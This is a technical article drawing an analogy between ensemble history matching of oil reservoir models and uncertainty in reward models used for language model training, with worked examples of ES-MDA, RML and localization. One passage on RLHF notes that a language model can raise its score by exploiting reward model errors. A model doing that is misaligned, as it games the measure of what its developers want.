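# Ensemble history matching as a template for reward model uncertainty

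## Reservoir models and reward models: the shared problem

History matching means adjusting a computer model of an oil or gas reservoir until its simulated output reproduces the production measured so far. Petroleum engineers do this to forecast how much a field will yield and to decide where to drill next. Many different models can reproduce the same production record, so engineers often fit a set of them, called an ensemble, and estimate a forecast's uncertainty from how much the models' predictions differ.

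Reward models pose a similar problem. A reward model is a neural network that scores responses to a prompt, and the scores are meant to predict human preference. Developers train language models to produce responses that score well. Several reward models can fit the same human choices about equally well but score an unfamiliar response very differently. Researchers have also built ensembles of reward models, but no published study appears to have applied the methods of ensemble history matching to them. Any case for using those methods on reward models therefore has to rest on separate evidence from each field.

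### What a reservoir simulator computes

A reservoir is a body of porous rock with oil, gas and water in its pores. A reservoir model divides the rock into a grid of cells and assigns each cell a porosity (the share of the rock's volume that is pore space) and a permeability (how easily fluid moves through it). Geologists also mark faults (fractures along which the rock has shifted), which may block the flow. The engineer adds the properties of the fluids and a schedule that sets which wells produce, which inject water, and how fast.

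The simulator then steps through time. At each step it balances the flow into and out of every cell against the change in what the cell stores. The flow between two neighbouring cells rises with the permeability and the pressure difference and falls with the viscosity of the fluid (Darcy's law). The simulator outputs the pressure and fluid content of every cell and the flow rates and pressures at the wells. Instruments on the real wells record only the well values, so engineers compare those with the simulator's output.

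The forward calculation gives one production curve for one set of cell values. History matching works backwards from the curve to the cells, and many sets of cell values lead to the same curve. For example, Etienam, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural-Operator Surrogates...*, used a synthetic test reservoir with 100,188 active cells, two producing wells and one water injector. Each cell has an unknown permeability and porosity, so there are about 200,000 unknowns, but the production record contains only about a hundred numbers. In a linear approximation, a hundred measurements can fix at most a hundred combinations of the unknowns, and everything else can vary without affecting the match. Etienam and colleagues point out that even noise-free data from three wells cannot resolve how the permeable rock connects between them, and those connections govern when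 injected water breaks through at a producer.

As a simple example of this ambiguity, suppose fluid flows from an injector to a producer through two equal blocks of rock, one after the other. Once the flow is steady, the pair behaves like uniform rock whose permeability is the harmonic mean of the two values. Permeabilities of 100 and 25 millidarcies give a mean of 40, as do 25 and 100, or 40 and 40. Rates and pressures at the two wells are therefore the same in all three cases. A new well at the boundary between the blocks would measure a different pressure in each case, because the first block accounts for a fifth of the total pressure drop in the first case, four fifths in the second and half in the third.

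The same thing happens in larger tests. In a synthetic gas-injection case from *Adaptive and accuracy-aware multiple data assimilation in a three step framework* (2026), nine wells supplied ten readings each of pressure and gas saturation, and the task was to recover the permeability of 10,000 cells. The fitted model matched the pressure changes at every well, although its permeability was wrong far from the wells. *An ensemble of graph generative models for assisted history matching* (2026) used a version of the Brugge field, a synthetic benchmark, as the hidden truth and found three solutions that matched its well data. The solutions recovered the broad porosity patterns of two rock formations, but the data only loosely constrained the position of the channels between wells. The solutions were noisier than the reference in a third formation, which was thin and produced under 1% of the fluid,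 because it had almost no effect on the well data.

Engineers, then, cannot choose among the matching models from production data alone. They narrow the choice with a prior, the spread of models they consider plausible before taking the production data into account. They build it from rock samples, measurements along the wells, seismic surveys and general knowledge of how such rocks form. The posterior is the narrower spread that remains plausible afterwards. Update algorithms move the members of the ensemble from the prior to the posterior, so that they serve as a sample from it. Where the data carry no information, the posterior should look like the prior, and the members should still differ.

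In a feature for the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Alexandre Emerick of the Brazilian oil company Petrobras warned that a good history match does not ensure a reliable forecast. But Emerick considered forecasting without a reasonable match worse, "most certainly temerarious (and probably meaningless)". Emerick gave limited data as one reason why uncertainty never disappears; another is that every model only approximates the physics. The technique has also spread beyond oil. JPT's *History Matching and Forecasting* (2026), an overview in the society's journal, includes work on tracking carbon dioxide stored underground.

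### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer or score an answer's quality, so developers train reward models on comparisons. They show an annotator a prompt x and two responses, and record which response the annotator prefers. These records are called preference data.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset. One language model, asked who the president of South Africa is, answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, but we cannot tell why from the comparison alone, because it fits both a reward model that gives higher scores to true answers and one that gives higher scores to long and cautious answers.

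To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r is the score, y⁺ the response that the annotator chose and y⁻ the one that lost. Equal scores imply a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training adjusts the parameters θ of the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

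L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))

over the n comparisons. A pair in which the chosen response leads by two points adds about 0.13 to the sum before averaging. If it trails by two points, the pair adds about 2.13, so training pushes hardest on the comparisons that the network currently gets wrong.

The network is usually a pretrained language model. Developers replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. In the simplest version, they train only the new layer. The score is then a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from the text, and fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. The data can't reveal a change to the weights that leaves the score difference in every comparison the same, much as well data can't reveal a change in the permeability of rock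 that no well responds to. Training the whole network increases the imbalance between weights and data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports dialogue experiments that trained networks of 220 million to 3 billion parameters on some 22,000 comparisons. The parameter count overstates how freely the weights can vary, since pretraining has already given them sensible values, but each comparison supplies only one binary choice.

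Two features of the Bradley–Terry formula matter for ensembles. First, the data determine only differences between scores. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so each ensemble member may settle on a different constant. The lowest or median score across members is then meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Second, the formula treats all annotators as if they shared one underlying preference. Liu and colleagues note that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, which leaves open whose preference the score should estimate.

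Once fitted, the reward model serves in one of two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score; the language model itself stays as it was. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the developer changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

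where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first has moved from the second. A larger τ holds π closer to its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect and the language model can raise its score by exploiting the errors, a situation that Eisenstein and colleagues call a "semi-adversarial dynamic". An ordinary reward model gives no warning when this happens. As *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, points out, it returns a single number and ignores the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

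### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

Reward models of this kind are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes between human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the reward from a rubric as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Another language model, acting as judge, typically assigns these scores.

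Preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but are opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026). Developers have responded to this trade-off in different ways. The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the largest departure from conventional reward models. It uses rules and test cases where a task allows them, and for other tasks the language model in training also acts as the judge, with rubrics to guide it and a small set of human annotations. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports a set of experiments on an Nvidia model in which a model judge with a rubric or an expert's answer supplied four of the five rewards and hidden tests supplied the fifth.

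Other developers still learn rewards from preferences. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules with two kinds of reward model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses automatic checks for code and logic. For tasks without such checks, it uses a reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. This model generates text, while older reward models output only a score, but it still learns from preference pairs with a loss similar to the Bradley–Terry loss. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with an RLHF stage that uses a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers excluded instruction-following and agent tasks from that stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a response met complex constraints.

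The classic reward model matters most for open-ended tasks, where nobody can write a decisive check. Replacing it with a rubric and a judge doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the judge is also a learned model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* identifies the method's strong dependence on the judge's quality as its drawback.

### Underspecification

Reservoir models and reward models share a problem that machine-learning researchers call underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. The harm appears off-distribution, when those models behave differently on inputs unlike the data they were fitted to.

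Their introductory example is an epidemic. A simple model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. One parameter, β, is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and another, D, is the average duration of the illness. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows as

I(t) ≈ I(0) · exp[(β − 1/D) t]

The early case counts therefore determine the difference β − 1/D but barely constrain β or D separately. Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. An illness that lasts 20 days with β = 0.15 fits, and so does an illness that lasts one day with β = 1.1. The two curves coincide during the early phase but diverge later, because the peak depends on the product R = βD. The largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. R is 3 for the long illness and 1.1 for the short one,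 so in a city of a million people the peaks would be about 300,000 and 4,300 simultaneous infections.

Testing on held-out data, the standard guard against overfitting, does not help here. If the modeller holds out some of the early days, both models predict them well. Only a different kind of information can distinguish the models, such as case counts from nearer the peak or clinical knowledge of how long the illness lasts. The clinical knowledge would act as a prior, as geology does for a reservoir.

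An oil forecast goes off-distribution when it covers a new well, a changed injection plan or years far beyond the record. A reward model goes off-distribution through its own use, because training against it moves the language model towards responses unlike those that annotators compared. Eisenstein and colleagues applied the idea of underspecification to reward models and found that models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out comparisons gave different scores after such a shift. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also reports that scores for the same responses differed across ten reward models trained on the same data.

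### The correspondence, part by part

The table pairs the elements of the two problems. Its last column lists four places where the analogy looks weak: where the prior comes from, what role physics plays, whether there is one true answer, and whether choosing a decision with the model may favor options the model gets wrong.

| Element | Oil reservoir | Reward model | Where the correspondence looks weak |
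|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Permeability and porosity of every cell; properties of faults | Weights of the network | Origin of the prior: geological evidence for the reservoir, pretraining and random initial weights for the network |
| Data | Rates and pressures at a few wells | Choices between pairs of responses | One true answer: the wells sample a single body of rock, while annotators may hold different preferences |
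| Fitted model | A reservoir model whose simulated output reproduces the production record | A network whose score differences predict the recorded choices | Physics: conservation of mass and Darcy's law bind every reservoir model, and no comparable law binds a score |
| Forecast | Future production, including from new wells or under a new plan | Scores for unfamiliar responses | No further weakness of its own |
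| Decision | Where to drill and how much to inject | Which response to return, or which behaviour to reinforce | Search for errors: training looks for high scores, including those that are high by mistake |

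## How ensemble history matching works

### From one hand-tuned model to an ensemble

History matching used to produce a single model, which an engineer adjusted by hand. The engineer ran the simulator, compared its curves with the measured ones, changed a plausible property and ran it again. Nobody can adjust 100,000 cells one at a time, so the engineer divided the reservoir into zones and adjusted each zone as a whole. Emerick (2012), in *History Matching and Uncertainty Characterization Using Ensemble-based Methods*, lists the usual complaints: the zones can be arbitrary, rock properties jump at their borders, and a model with so few adjustable numbers often cannot reproduce the data well.

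Optimisation programs later took over much of the search. They look for the model m that minimises

O(m) = ½ (g(m) − d_obs)ᵀ C_D⁻¹ (g(m) − d_obs) + ½ (m − m_pr)ᵀ C_M⁻¹ (m − m_pr)

Here m is the list of unknown rock properties, g(m) is the production that the simulator computes from them, d_obs is the measured production, and m_pr is the geologists' best guess of m before any production data. C_D and C_M are covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each quantity and how much each pair varies together. C_D describes the measurement errors and C_M the uncertainty in m_pr. The first term grows as the simulated production moves away from the measured production, and the second grows as m moves away from m_pr. If both uncertainties are Gaussian, the minimum is the single most probable model, but it gives only one forecast, with no error bar.

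The same formula defines the posterior, because the probability density of a model is proportional to exp(−O(m)). To measure uncertainty, an ensemble has to be a sample from that distribution. Emerick stresses that producing several matched models is not enough. If a team tunes twenty models by hand, their spread depends on where each engineer started and when they stopped.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) samples the posterior correctly if it runs for long enough. It moves from model to model, accepting or rejecting each proposed step so that it visits models in proportion to their probability. Each proposal normally requires a simulation. Emerick ran a long chain on a small test reservoir that took ten seconds to simulate, and the run took the equivalent of two million simulations, or about 230 days of computing on one machine. An ensemble Kalman filter with 100 members took the equivalent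 of 385 simulations on the same problem. Ensemble methods save this computation by giving up the guarantee of correct sampling, so their accuracy has to be tested against a known answer.

### The ensemble Kalman update

The original Kalman filter tracks the mean and covariance of an uncertain system and updates both whenever a measurement arrives. With 200,000 unknowns, the covariance matrix would have 40 billion entries. The ensemble Kalman filter, which Geir Evensen introduced in oceanography in 1994, replaces the matrix with a set of models and estimates the few covariances it needs from their spread. Petroleum engineers first used it to predict pressures inside a wellbore and then to update the permeability of the rock around wells.

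An update begins with draws from the geological prior. In one of Emerick's test cases, the logarithm of permeability had a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 in each of 3,600 cells, so a typical cell lay between 55 and 400 millidarcies. Permeability was correlated between nearby cells, over a range of 25 cells along one diagonal and seven cells across it. A random generator with those settings produced 100 different plausible reservoirs that had not yet been matched to any data.

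The engineer then simulates every member and compares the results across the ensemble. Suppose members with more permeable rock between an injector and a producer also tend to produce water early. The permeability there then has a covariance with the water rate, and a measured water rate carries information about that rock. The update uses these covariances to correct each member j:

m_j′ = m_j + C_MD (C_DD + C_D)⁻¹ (d_obs + ε_j − d_j)

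The last column below gives the values for a reservoir with only two unknowns, which the next part works through by hand.

| Symbol | Meaning | Two-zone example |
|---|---|---|
| m_j, m_j′ | Parameters of member j before and after the update | A pair (m₁, m₂) |
| d_j | Data that the simulator computes from m_j | m₁ + m₂ |
| d_obs | Measured data | 2 |
| C_D | Covariance matrix of the measurement errors | 0.1 |
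| ε_j | Random noise with mean zero and covariance C_D, with a separate draw for each member | One random number |
| C_MD | Covariance between parameters and computed data across the members | 1 for each zone |
| C_DD | Covariance of the computed data across the members | 2 |

With N members, C_MD is the sum of (m_j − m̄)(d_j − d̄)ᵀ over all members, divided by N − 1, where a bar marks the ensemble average. C_DD is calculated the same way from the computed data alone.

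The last bracket in the update is the difference between the member's copy of the data and its prediction. The product in front of it, the Kalman gain, converts that difference into parameter changes, much like the slope of a regression line. A parameter that varies strongly with the data changes a lot, and one that has no correlation with the data does not change. Large measurement errors shrink every correction. The calculation needs only the simulator's inputs and outputs, not its derivatives. This matters because, as *Adaptive and accuracy-aware multiple data assimilation in a three step framework* points out, reservoir simulators usually do not supply derivatives.

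The filter takes the data in time order. At each step it updates both the rock properties and the current pressures and fluid contents, so that the simulation can continue from that date. But the updated pressures may differ from those the updated rock properties would have produced, and Emerick notes that the update can even yield negative pressures or fluid volumes larger than the pore space. The ensemble smoother, a later variant, avoids this problem by updating only the rock properties and running every simulation from the beginning. It applies the update once, using all the data together.

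### Two rock zones, worked by hand

Suppose a reservoir has two zones with parameters m₁ and m₂. Before any measurement, the parameters are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A measurement of m₁ + m₂ at a well gives 2, with an error variance of 0.1.

The sum has a prior variance of 2, and each parameter has a covariance of 1 with it. The gain for each zone is therefore 1/(2 + 0.1) = 0.476. The prior mean implies a sum of 0, which is 2 below the measurement, so the mean of each zone moves from 0 to 0.476 × 2 = 0.95. The new mean of the sum is 1.90, which is less than 2 because the prior still pulls both zones towards zero.

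The variance of the sum falls by 2²/2.1 = 1.905, from 2 to 0.095. The difference m₁ − m₂ has a covariance of 1 − 1 = 0 with the sum, so the update leaves its mean at 0 and its variance at 2. Each zone's parameter still has a variance of 0.52, and the two parameters now have a correlation of −0.91, because a high value in one zone requires a low value in the other.

The same pattern appears in a single member with a prior draw of (0.5, −1.0), whose sum is −0.5. Suppose noise changes this member's copy of the measurement from 2 to 2.2, which is 2.7 above the sum. Both parameters then rise by 2.7/2.1 = 1.29, to (1.79, 0.29). Their sum is now 2.07, close to the data, and their difference is still 1.5.

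Without the noise added to the data, the ensemble becomes overconfident. If every member were updated toward exactly 2, the variance of the sum would shrink to 0.0045, about a twentieth of the correct value. The noise contributes the missing 0.0907. It reflects the instrument's error, which means the true sum might well be 1.8 or 2.2.

Suppose the operator plans a new well whose output depends on the difference between the zones. Although every ensemble member matches the old well, the forecast for the new well is as uncertain as it was before matching, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The single best model, (0.95, 0.95), would forecast a difference of zero without showing this uncertainty.

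All of that uncertainty comes from the prior. If the geologists had assigned each zone a variance of 0.25, the ensemble would still have matched the measurement to within about one standard deviation of its error, but the forecast variance would have been 0.5 instead of 2. Nobody could tell from the old well's production data which prior was right. A reward model ensemble would depend on its prior in the same way. Where the comparisons do not constrain a score, the members will still disagree as much as they did at the start, even after a perfect update.

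### Several small updates instead of one

In the two-zone example, the data depend linearly on the parameters, so one update gives the exact posterior if the ensemble is large. Real reservoirs respond nonlinearly, so the gain is the slope of a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. A member that starts far from the data can then overshoot and end with unrealistically high or low permeability. The filter reduces this problem by making many corrections over the production history. The smoother makes one large correction, and in difficult cases it often matches the data poorly.

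Emerick's thesis introduced the ensemble smoother with multiple data assimilation, or ES-MDA, which splits the jump into several smaller ones. Each pass simulates the members afresh, recomputes the covariances and applies the same data again, with the error variance multiplied by a factor α:

m_j(k+1) = m_j(k) + C_MD(k) [C_DD(k) + α_k C_D]⁻¹ [d_obs + √α_k ε_j(k) − d_j(k)]

The index k counts the passes. A larger α makes the data look less reliable, so the members move less. The noise also grows with α, and each member receives a new draw of it at every pass, as Emerick's derivation requires. The new draws also keep a member from being fitted to the same outlier each time.

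Using the same measurements four times sounds like counting them four times. A condition on the factors prevents that:

1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + … + 1/α_K = 1, where K is the number of passes

This follows from the Gaussian likelihood, which for one measurement is exp(−miss²/2σ²), where σ² is the error variance. Multiplying σ² by α raises the likelihood to the power 1/α. Successive passes multiply these powers together, so the exponents add. If they add to one, the passes together apply the full likelihood exactly once.

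The two-zone example confirms this. Precision is the inverse of the variance, and precisions add when independent pieces of information combine. The sum starts with a precision of 1/2 = 0.5, and the measurement adds 1/0.1 = 10, which gives a total of 10.5 and a variance of 0.095. With two passes and α = 2, the error variance is 0.2 each time, so each pass adds 5 and the total is again 10.5. Two passes with the original error variance would add 10 each and give a variance of 0.049, about half of what the data justify.

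Emerick proved that single and multiple assimilation are equivalent for linear problems with Gaussian uncertainties. No such proof exists for nonlinear problems, where multiple assimilation is a practical remedy, much like the damping that optimisation programs apply to their early steps.

The simplest schedule sets every factor equal to the number of passes, typically four. Unequal factors such as 8, 8, 4 and 2 also satisfy the condition, and they damp the early updates more, when the members are still far from the data. If a fixed schedule ends with a poor match, the engineer has to start again with more passes, because the finished run has already used the full weight of the data.

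Adaptive versions choose each factor α as they go. A common rule sets it to a quarter of the average squared mismatch, measured in units of the data error, so a poor match leads to a small step. *Adaptive and accuracy-aware multiple data assimilation in a three step framework* proposes a variant that begins with large steps. If the match is still poor when the sum of the exponents is about to reach one, the variant uses only part of the remaining weight so that it can make more passes. On a nonlinear test problem with two parameters, it matched the data nearly as well in an average of six passes as a fixed schedule did in eight. Two other adaptive versions stopped after three passes and matched the data less well.

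### Randomized maximum likelihood

Another way to build an ensemble is to run an optimisation for each member. The method, called randomized maximum likelihood or RML, starts from the function O(m) and randomises both of its targets. Lima, Emerick and Ortiz (2019), in *Data-Space Inversion with Ensemble Smoother*, write the problem for one member in essentially this form:

minimise ½ (g(m) − d_j*)ᵀ C_D⁻¹ (g(m) − d_j*) + ½ (m − m_j)ᵀ C_M⁻¹ (m − m_j)

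Here m_j is the member's draw from the prior, and d_j* is its copy of the data with random noise added. Each member therefore has to fit its copy of the data while staying as close as possible to its prior draw. Where the data carry no information, the member stays at that draw.

In the two-zone example, the member that starts at (0.5, −1.0) with noisy data of 2.2 minimises

½ [(m₁ − 0.5)² + (m₂ + 1)²] + ½ (m₁ + m₂ − 2.2)²/0.1

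Setting both derivatives to zero shows that the two parameters must rise by the same amount, δ, with 0.1δ = 2.7 − 2δ, so δ = 1.29, the same shift the Kalman update produced. RML samples the posterior exactly in linear problems like this one, but *Hybrid iterative ensemble smoother for history matching of hierarchical models* (2022) notes that exact sampling is not guaranteed in nonlinear ones.

The Kalman methods and RML give different results when quite different models fit equally well. Suppose a parameter m has a standard normal prior and must satisfy m² = 1, up to a small error. The posterior has two peaks, near −1 and near 1. The Kalman methods apply one gain to all members, based on the covariance between m and m². In a large ensemble, that covariance is zero because positive and negative values cancel, so the gain is zero and no member moves. RML updates each member using the slope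 at that member's position. A member that starts at 0.5 moves to about 1 and one that starts at −0.5 moves to about −1, so the ensemble covers both peaks.

RML requires a separate minimisation for every ensemble member. With hundreds of thousands of parameters, this is practical only with gradients, the derivatives of the mismatch with respect to each parameter. The adjoint method computes them all in one extra calculation that runs backwards through the simulated time steps, but its code has to be part of the simulator or have access to the simulator's internal results. Emerick described adjoint code as uncommon in commercial simulators, which is a large part of why ES-MDA became more popular.

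Reward model training already computes gradients by backpropagation, so the ability to work without derivatives is worth much less there than in history matching. RML would need a different data term, though, because an annotator's choice between two responses is not a number with a Gaussian error. A developer would have to randomise the comparisons in some other way.

### Repairs for small ensembles

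The two-zone calculation used exact covariances. Real ensemble methods estimate them from a limited number of members, typically about 100 according to *Integrating Score-Based Diffusion Models with Machine Learning-Enhanced Localization for Advanced Data Assimilation* (2025), so the estimates contain chance correlations.

In the prior of the two-zone example, the sum and the difference are independent, but among 50 random members they will still show some correlation, typically about 0.14 in either direction. The update uses this chance correlation as if it were real, so data about the sum shift the difference and remove about 2% of its variance (0.14 squared). One measurement does little harm, but each further independent measurement removes a similar share. Fifty members can differ from one another in only 49 independent directions, and accurate data soon remove the spread along them.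 The result is ensemble collapse, a loss of spread that the data do not justify, in which the members agree even about quantities that nobody has measured.

Silva, Seabra and Emerick (2025) measured the effect in *Mitigating Loss of Variance in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, using a version of PUNQ-S3, a benchmark modelled on a real field. They estimated 15 parameters, such as porosity multipliers for each layer and the size of the surrounding aquifer, from 1,530 data points. They also gave every ensemble member five dummy parameters that the simulator did not use. The data therefore contain no information about the dummies, so any variance the dummies lose is sampling error. The table shows the results after four passes of ES-MDA.

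| Members | Localization | Average data mismatch | Variance kept, real parameters | Variance kept, dummy parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | 0.4 | 24% | 97% |
| 50 | None | 0.4 | 3% | 13% |
| 50 | From the ensemble's own correlations | 0.5 | 18% | 66% |
| 50 | With a machine-learning model | 0.5 | 42% | 87% |
| 200 | None | 0.4 | 14% | 59% |
| 200 | With a machine-learning model | 0.4 | 32% | 97% |

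The small ensemble without repairs kept 3% of the variance of the real parameters, while the large reference ensemble kept 24%. Both matched the data equally well, so the quality of the match did not reveal the collapse. The dummy parameters did, and adding them takes almost no extra work.

Localization, the standard fix, suppresses correlations that are probably accidental. The engineer multiplies each entry of the Kalman gain by a number between 0 and 1, which usually depends on the distance between the cell and the well that supplied the measurement. A common choice, the Gaspari–Cohn function, equals 1 at the well and falls to 0.68 at half a chosen length, 0.21 at the full length and zero at twice that length. The idea is that a well responds mostly to the rock around it, so an apparent correlation with a distant cell is likely to be noise.

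Localization also gives the ensemble more freedom to fit the data. Without it, every updated member is a weighted combination of the original members, so an ensemble of 100 has only about 100 weights per member to match all the wells at once. With localization, the weights can vary from one part of the field to another. But if the chosen localization length is too short, the update ignores real connections, and if it is too long, chance correlations affect the update.

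Distance is no help for parameters that have no location, such as the compressibility of the rock. The weights of a reward model have no position in space either, so distance-based localization has no direct counterpart for them. Methods that do without distance rely on the strength of the correlation. One of them, which Silva and colleagues used as their starting point, multiplies each entry of the gain by

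ρ² / [ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/N]

where ρ is the true correlation between a parameter and a computed measurement and N is the number of members. With 50 members, a correlation of 0.5 keeps 91% of its effect and a correlation of 0.1 keeps 33%. The difficulty is that nobody knows the true correlation. Inserting the ensemble's own estimate lets part of the noise back in, and the dummies in the third row of the table accordingly kept only 66% of their variance.

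Silva and colleagues therefore trained a fast machine-learning model on the simulations they had already run, used it to predict the data for 5,000 additional members, and computed the correlations from those. This protected the dummy parameters better but left too much spread in the real ones. The real parameters kept 42% of their variance with 50 members and 32% with 200, compared with 24% in the reference.

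Inflation counteracts the loss of spread by multiplying each member's deviation from the ensemble average by a factor slightly above one, which widens the ensemble without changing the average. (The ES-MDA literature also calls the factors α "inflation factors", but those enlarge the assumed data errors.) Uniform inflation also widens the spread where it was already correct. In the two-zone example, suppose chance correlations have cut the variance of the difference from 2 to 0.5. Doubling all deviations restores it to 2, but also raises the variance of the sum from its correct value of 0.095 to 0.38, which spoils the match to the data.

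Inflation has long been common in weather forecasting and oceanography, where new observations keep arriving and the ensemble must keep enough spread to respond to them. Emerick found it rare in reservoir work and, after comparing several remedies, judged distance-based localization the most effective. Etienam and colleagues do use mild inflation, with a factor of 1.01, between two stages of fitting.

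### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

ES-MDA remains a standard starting point, and much recent work changes what the algorithm updates. Kalman corrections suit quantities that vary smoothly and follow a roughly Gaussian distribution. A buried river channel has sharp edges, and averaging several channels in different places produces an unrealistic blur. *Enhancing the Parameterization of Reservoir Properties for Data Assimilation Using Deep VAE-GAN* (2026) and *Parameterization method of reservoir properties for ensemble-based data assimilation* (2026) both address this with generative neural networks. Such a network learns from example reservoirs to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic map of the rock. ES-MDA then adjusts the list, and the network converts each updated list into a new map.

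Other work speeds up the simulations by using a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the simulator in a fraction of the time. The test by Etienam and colleagues used 190 members and ten iterations, or 1,900 simulations, each of which would have taken four to five minutes. Their surrogate needs 0.579 seconds, and the whole inversion finishes within an hour on one graphics processor. Including the simulations needed to train and check the surrogate, however, the overall speed-up is less than tenfold.

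Fast surrogates also make MCMC practical again. *Multimodal Auto-regressive Transformer Surrogate for Modeling Variable Operations and Quantifying Uncertainty* (2026) used MCMC for carbon dioxide storage, with 20 chains in parallel. The quickest of three runs took 34,400 iterations, or 688,000 evaluations. At 13 minutes per full simulation on 32 processor cores, these would have taken about 17 years to run one after another, whereas the surrogate took 0.064 seconds per evaluation. Some of the true values fell outside the posterior's high-probability range. The paper suggests this may be because its method assumed that the surrogate was equally accurate everywhere, when the surrogate's errors probably vary with the geology and the way the wells operate.

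A surrogate is a model fitted to examples, so it can fail on reservoirs unlike those in its training set. According to *Physics-Constrained Soft Actor-Critic for Simulator-in-the-Loop Petroleum Reservoir History Matching* (2026), surrogates need representative training simulations and a final check on the full simulator. The paper's method keeps the full simulator and uses reinforcement learning to propose candidate models. The reward combines the fit to the data with penalties for impossible rock properties.

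The surrogates that JPT selected for its annual overview in April 2025 modeled only two-dimensional reservoirs or sections of a field, so their results call for some caution. A year later, JPT reported a surrogate that was more than 100 times faster than full simulation and still worked under moderate geological variation.

Lima and colleagues take a different shortcut, called data-space inversion. They simulate each prior member through both the past and the future, then apply ES-MDA to the production curves instead of the rock models, so that past measurements correct the forecast directly. On a real field with a long history and many wells, the forecasts were comparable to those from ordinary ensemble history matching, which can take months. However, the method cannot produce an updated reservoir model, and its forecast holds only for the production plan in the original simulations, so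 an engineer who wants to compare several plans still needs the models.

Gradient-based fitting is also returning. JPT's 2026 overview describes a method by Duc Le and colleagues, including engineers at Occidental Petroleum, that obtains adjoint gradients from commercial simulators without access to their source code. The method reads the files a simulator saves for restarting and does the backward calculation outside the program. Le's team tested it on large, complex field models. A more radical approach is to write the simulator so that a computer can differentiate every step automatically. *Differentiable multiphase flow model for physics-informed machine learning in reservoir pressure management* (2025) takes this approach to the flow of several fluids, so gradients can pass through the simulator and a neural network in one calculation.

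Surrogates can supply gradients too, because they are neural networks. Seabra, Mücke and colleagues (2024), in *AI enhanced data assimilation and uncertainty quantification applied to Geological Carbon Storage*, used surrogates in both ES-MDA and RML on a small reservoir with buried channels and a grid of 32 by 32 cells. Replacing some of the simulations in ES-MDA with a surrogate could cut the running time by half or more. In RML, the surrogate supplied the gradients and the full simulator produced the final forecasts. In this one test case, RML described the uncertainty better than ordinary ES-MDA.

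## What theory says an ensemble's spread can measure

### The prior sets the spread where data carry no information

Suppose the unknowns in a model divide into a part a that affects the measured data and a part b that does not. The likelihood (the probability of the data given the unknowns) then depends on a alone, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

p(a, b | data) ∝ p(data | a) · p(a) · p(b | a)

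Therefore, p(b | a, data) = p(b | a). For any given value of a, b has the same spread after fitting as it had in the prior. This holds without Gaussian or linear assumptions, and more data of the same kind do not change it. So the spread of a perfectly sampled ensemble measures how tightly the data constrain a, but for b it only reproduces the width that somebody chose for the prior.

For linear problems with Gaussian uncertainties, Spantini, Solonen and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal low-rank approximations of Bayesian linear inverse problems*, write the posterior covariance as the prior covariance minus a correction. If a matrix G turns parameters into computed data, then

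C_post = C_M − C_M Gᵀ (G C_M Gᵀ + C_D)⁻¹ G C_M

They also show how to find the directions in which the data matter most. Along each direction, the update leaves a fraction 1/(1 + δ²) of the prior variance, where δ² is the ratio of the information in the data to the information in the prior. In the two-zone reservoir, δ² is 20 for the sum and 0 for the difference, so the sum keeps 1/21 of its prior variance and the difference keeps all of it. In problems with many parameters, the data often change the prior in only a few directions, according to *Optimal low-rank approximations for linear Gaussian inverse problems on Hilbert spaces* (2025).

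The formula for C_post contains no measured value, so in this setting the ensemble's spread cannot show that the model is wrong. If the well reading in the two-zone example had been 20 instead of 2, the ensemble's average would have moved but its spread would have stayed the same. A reading of 20 is about 14 standard deviations from what the prior predicts, which would make any engineer suspect the model.

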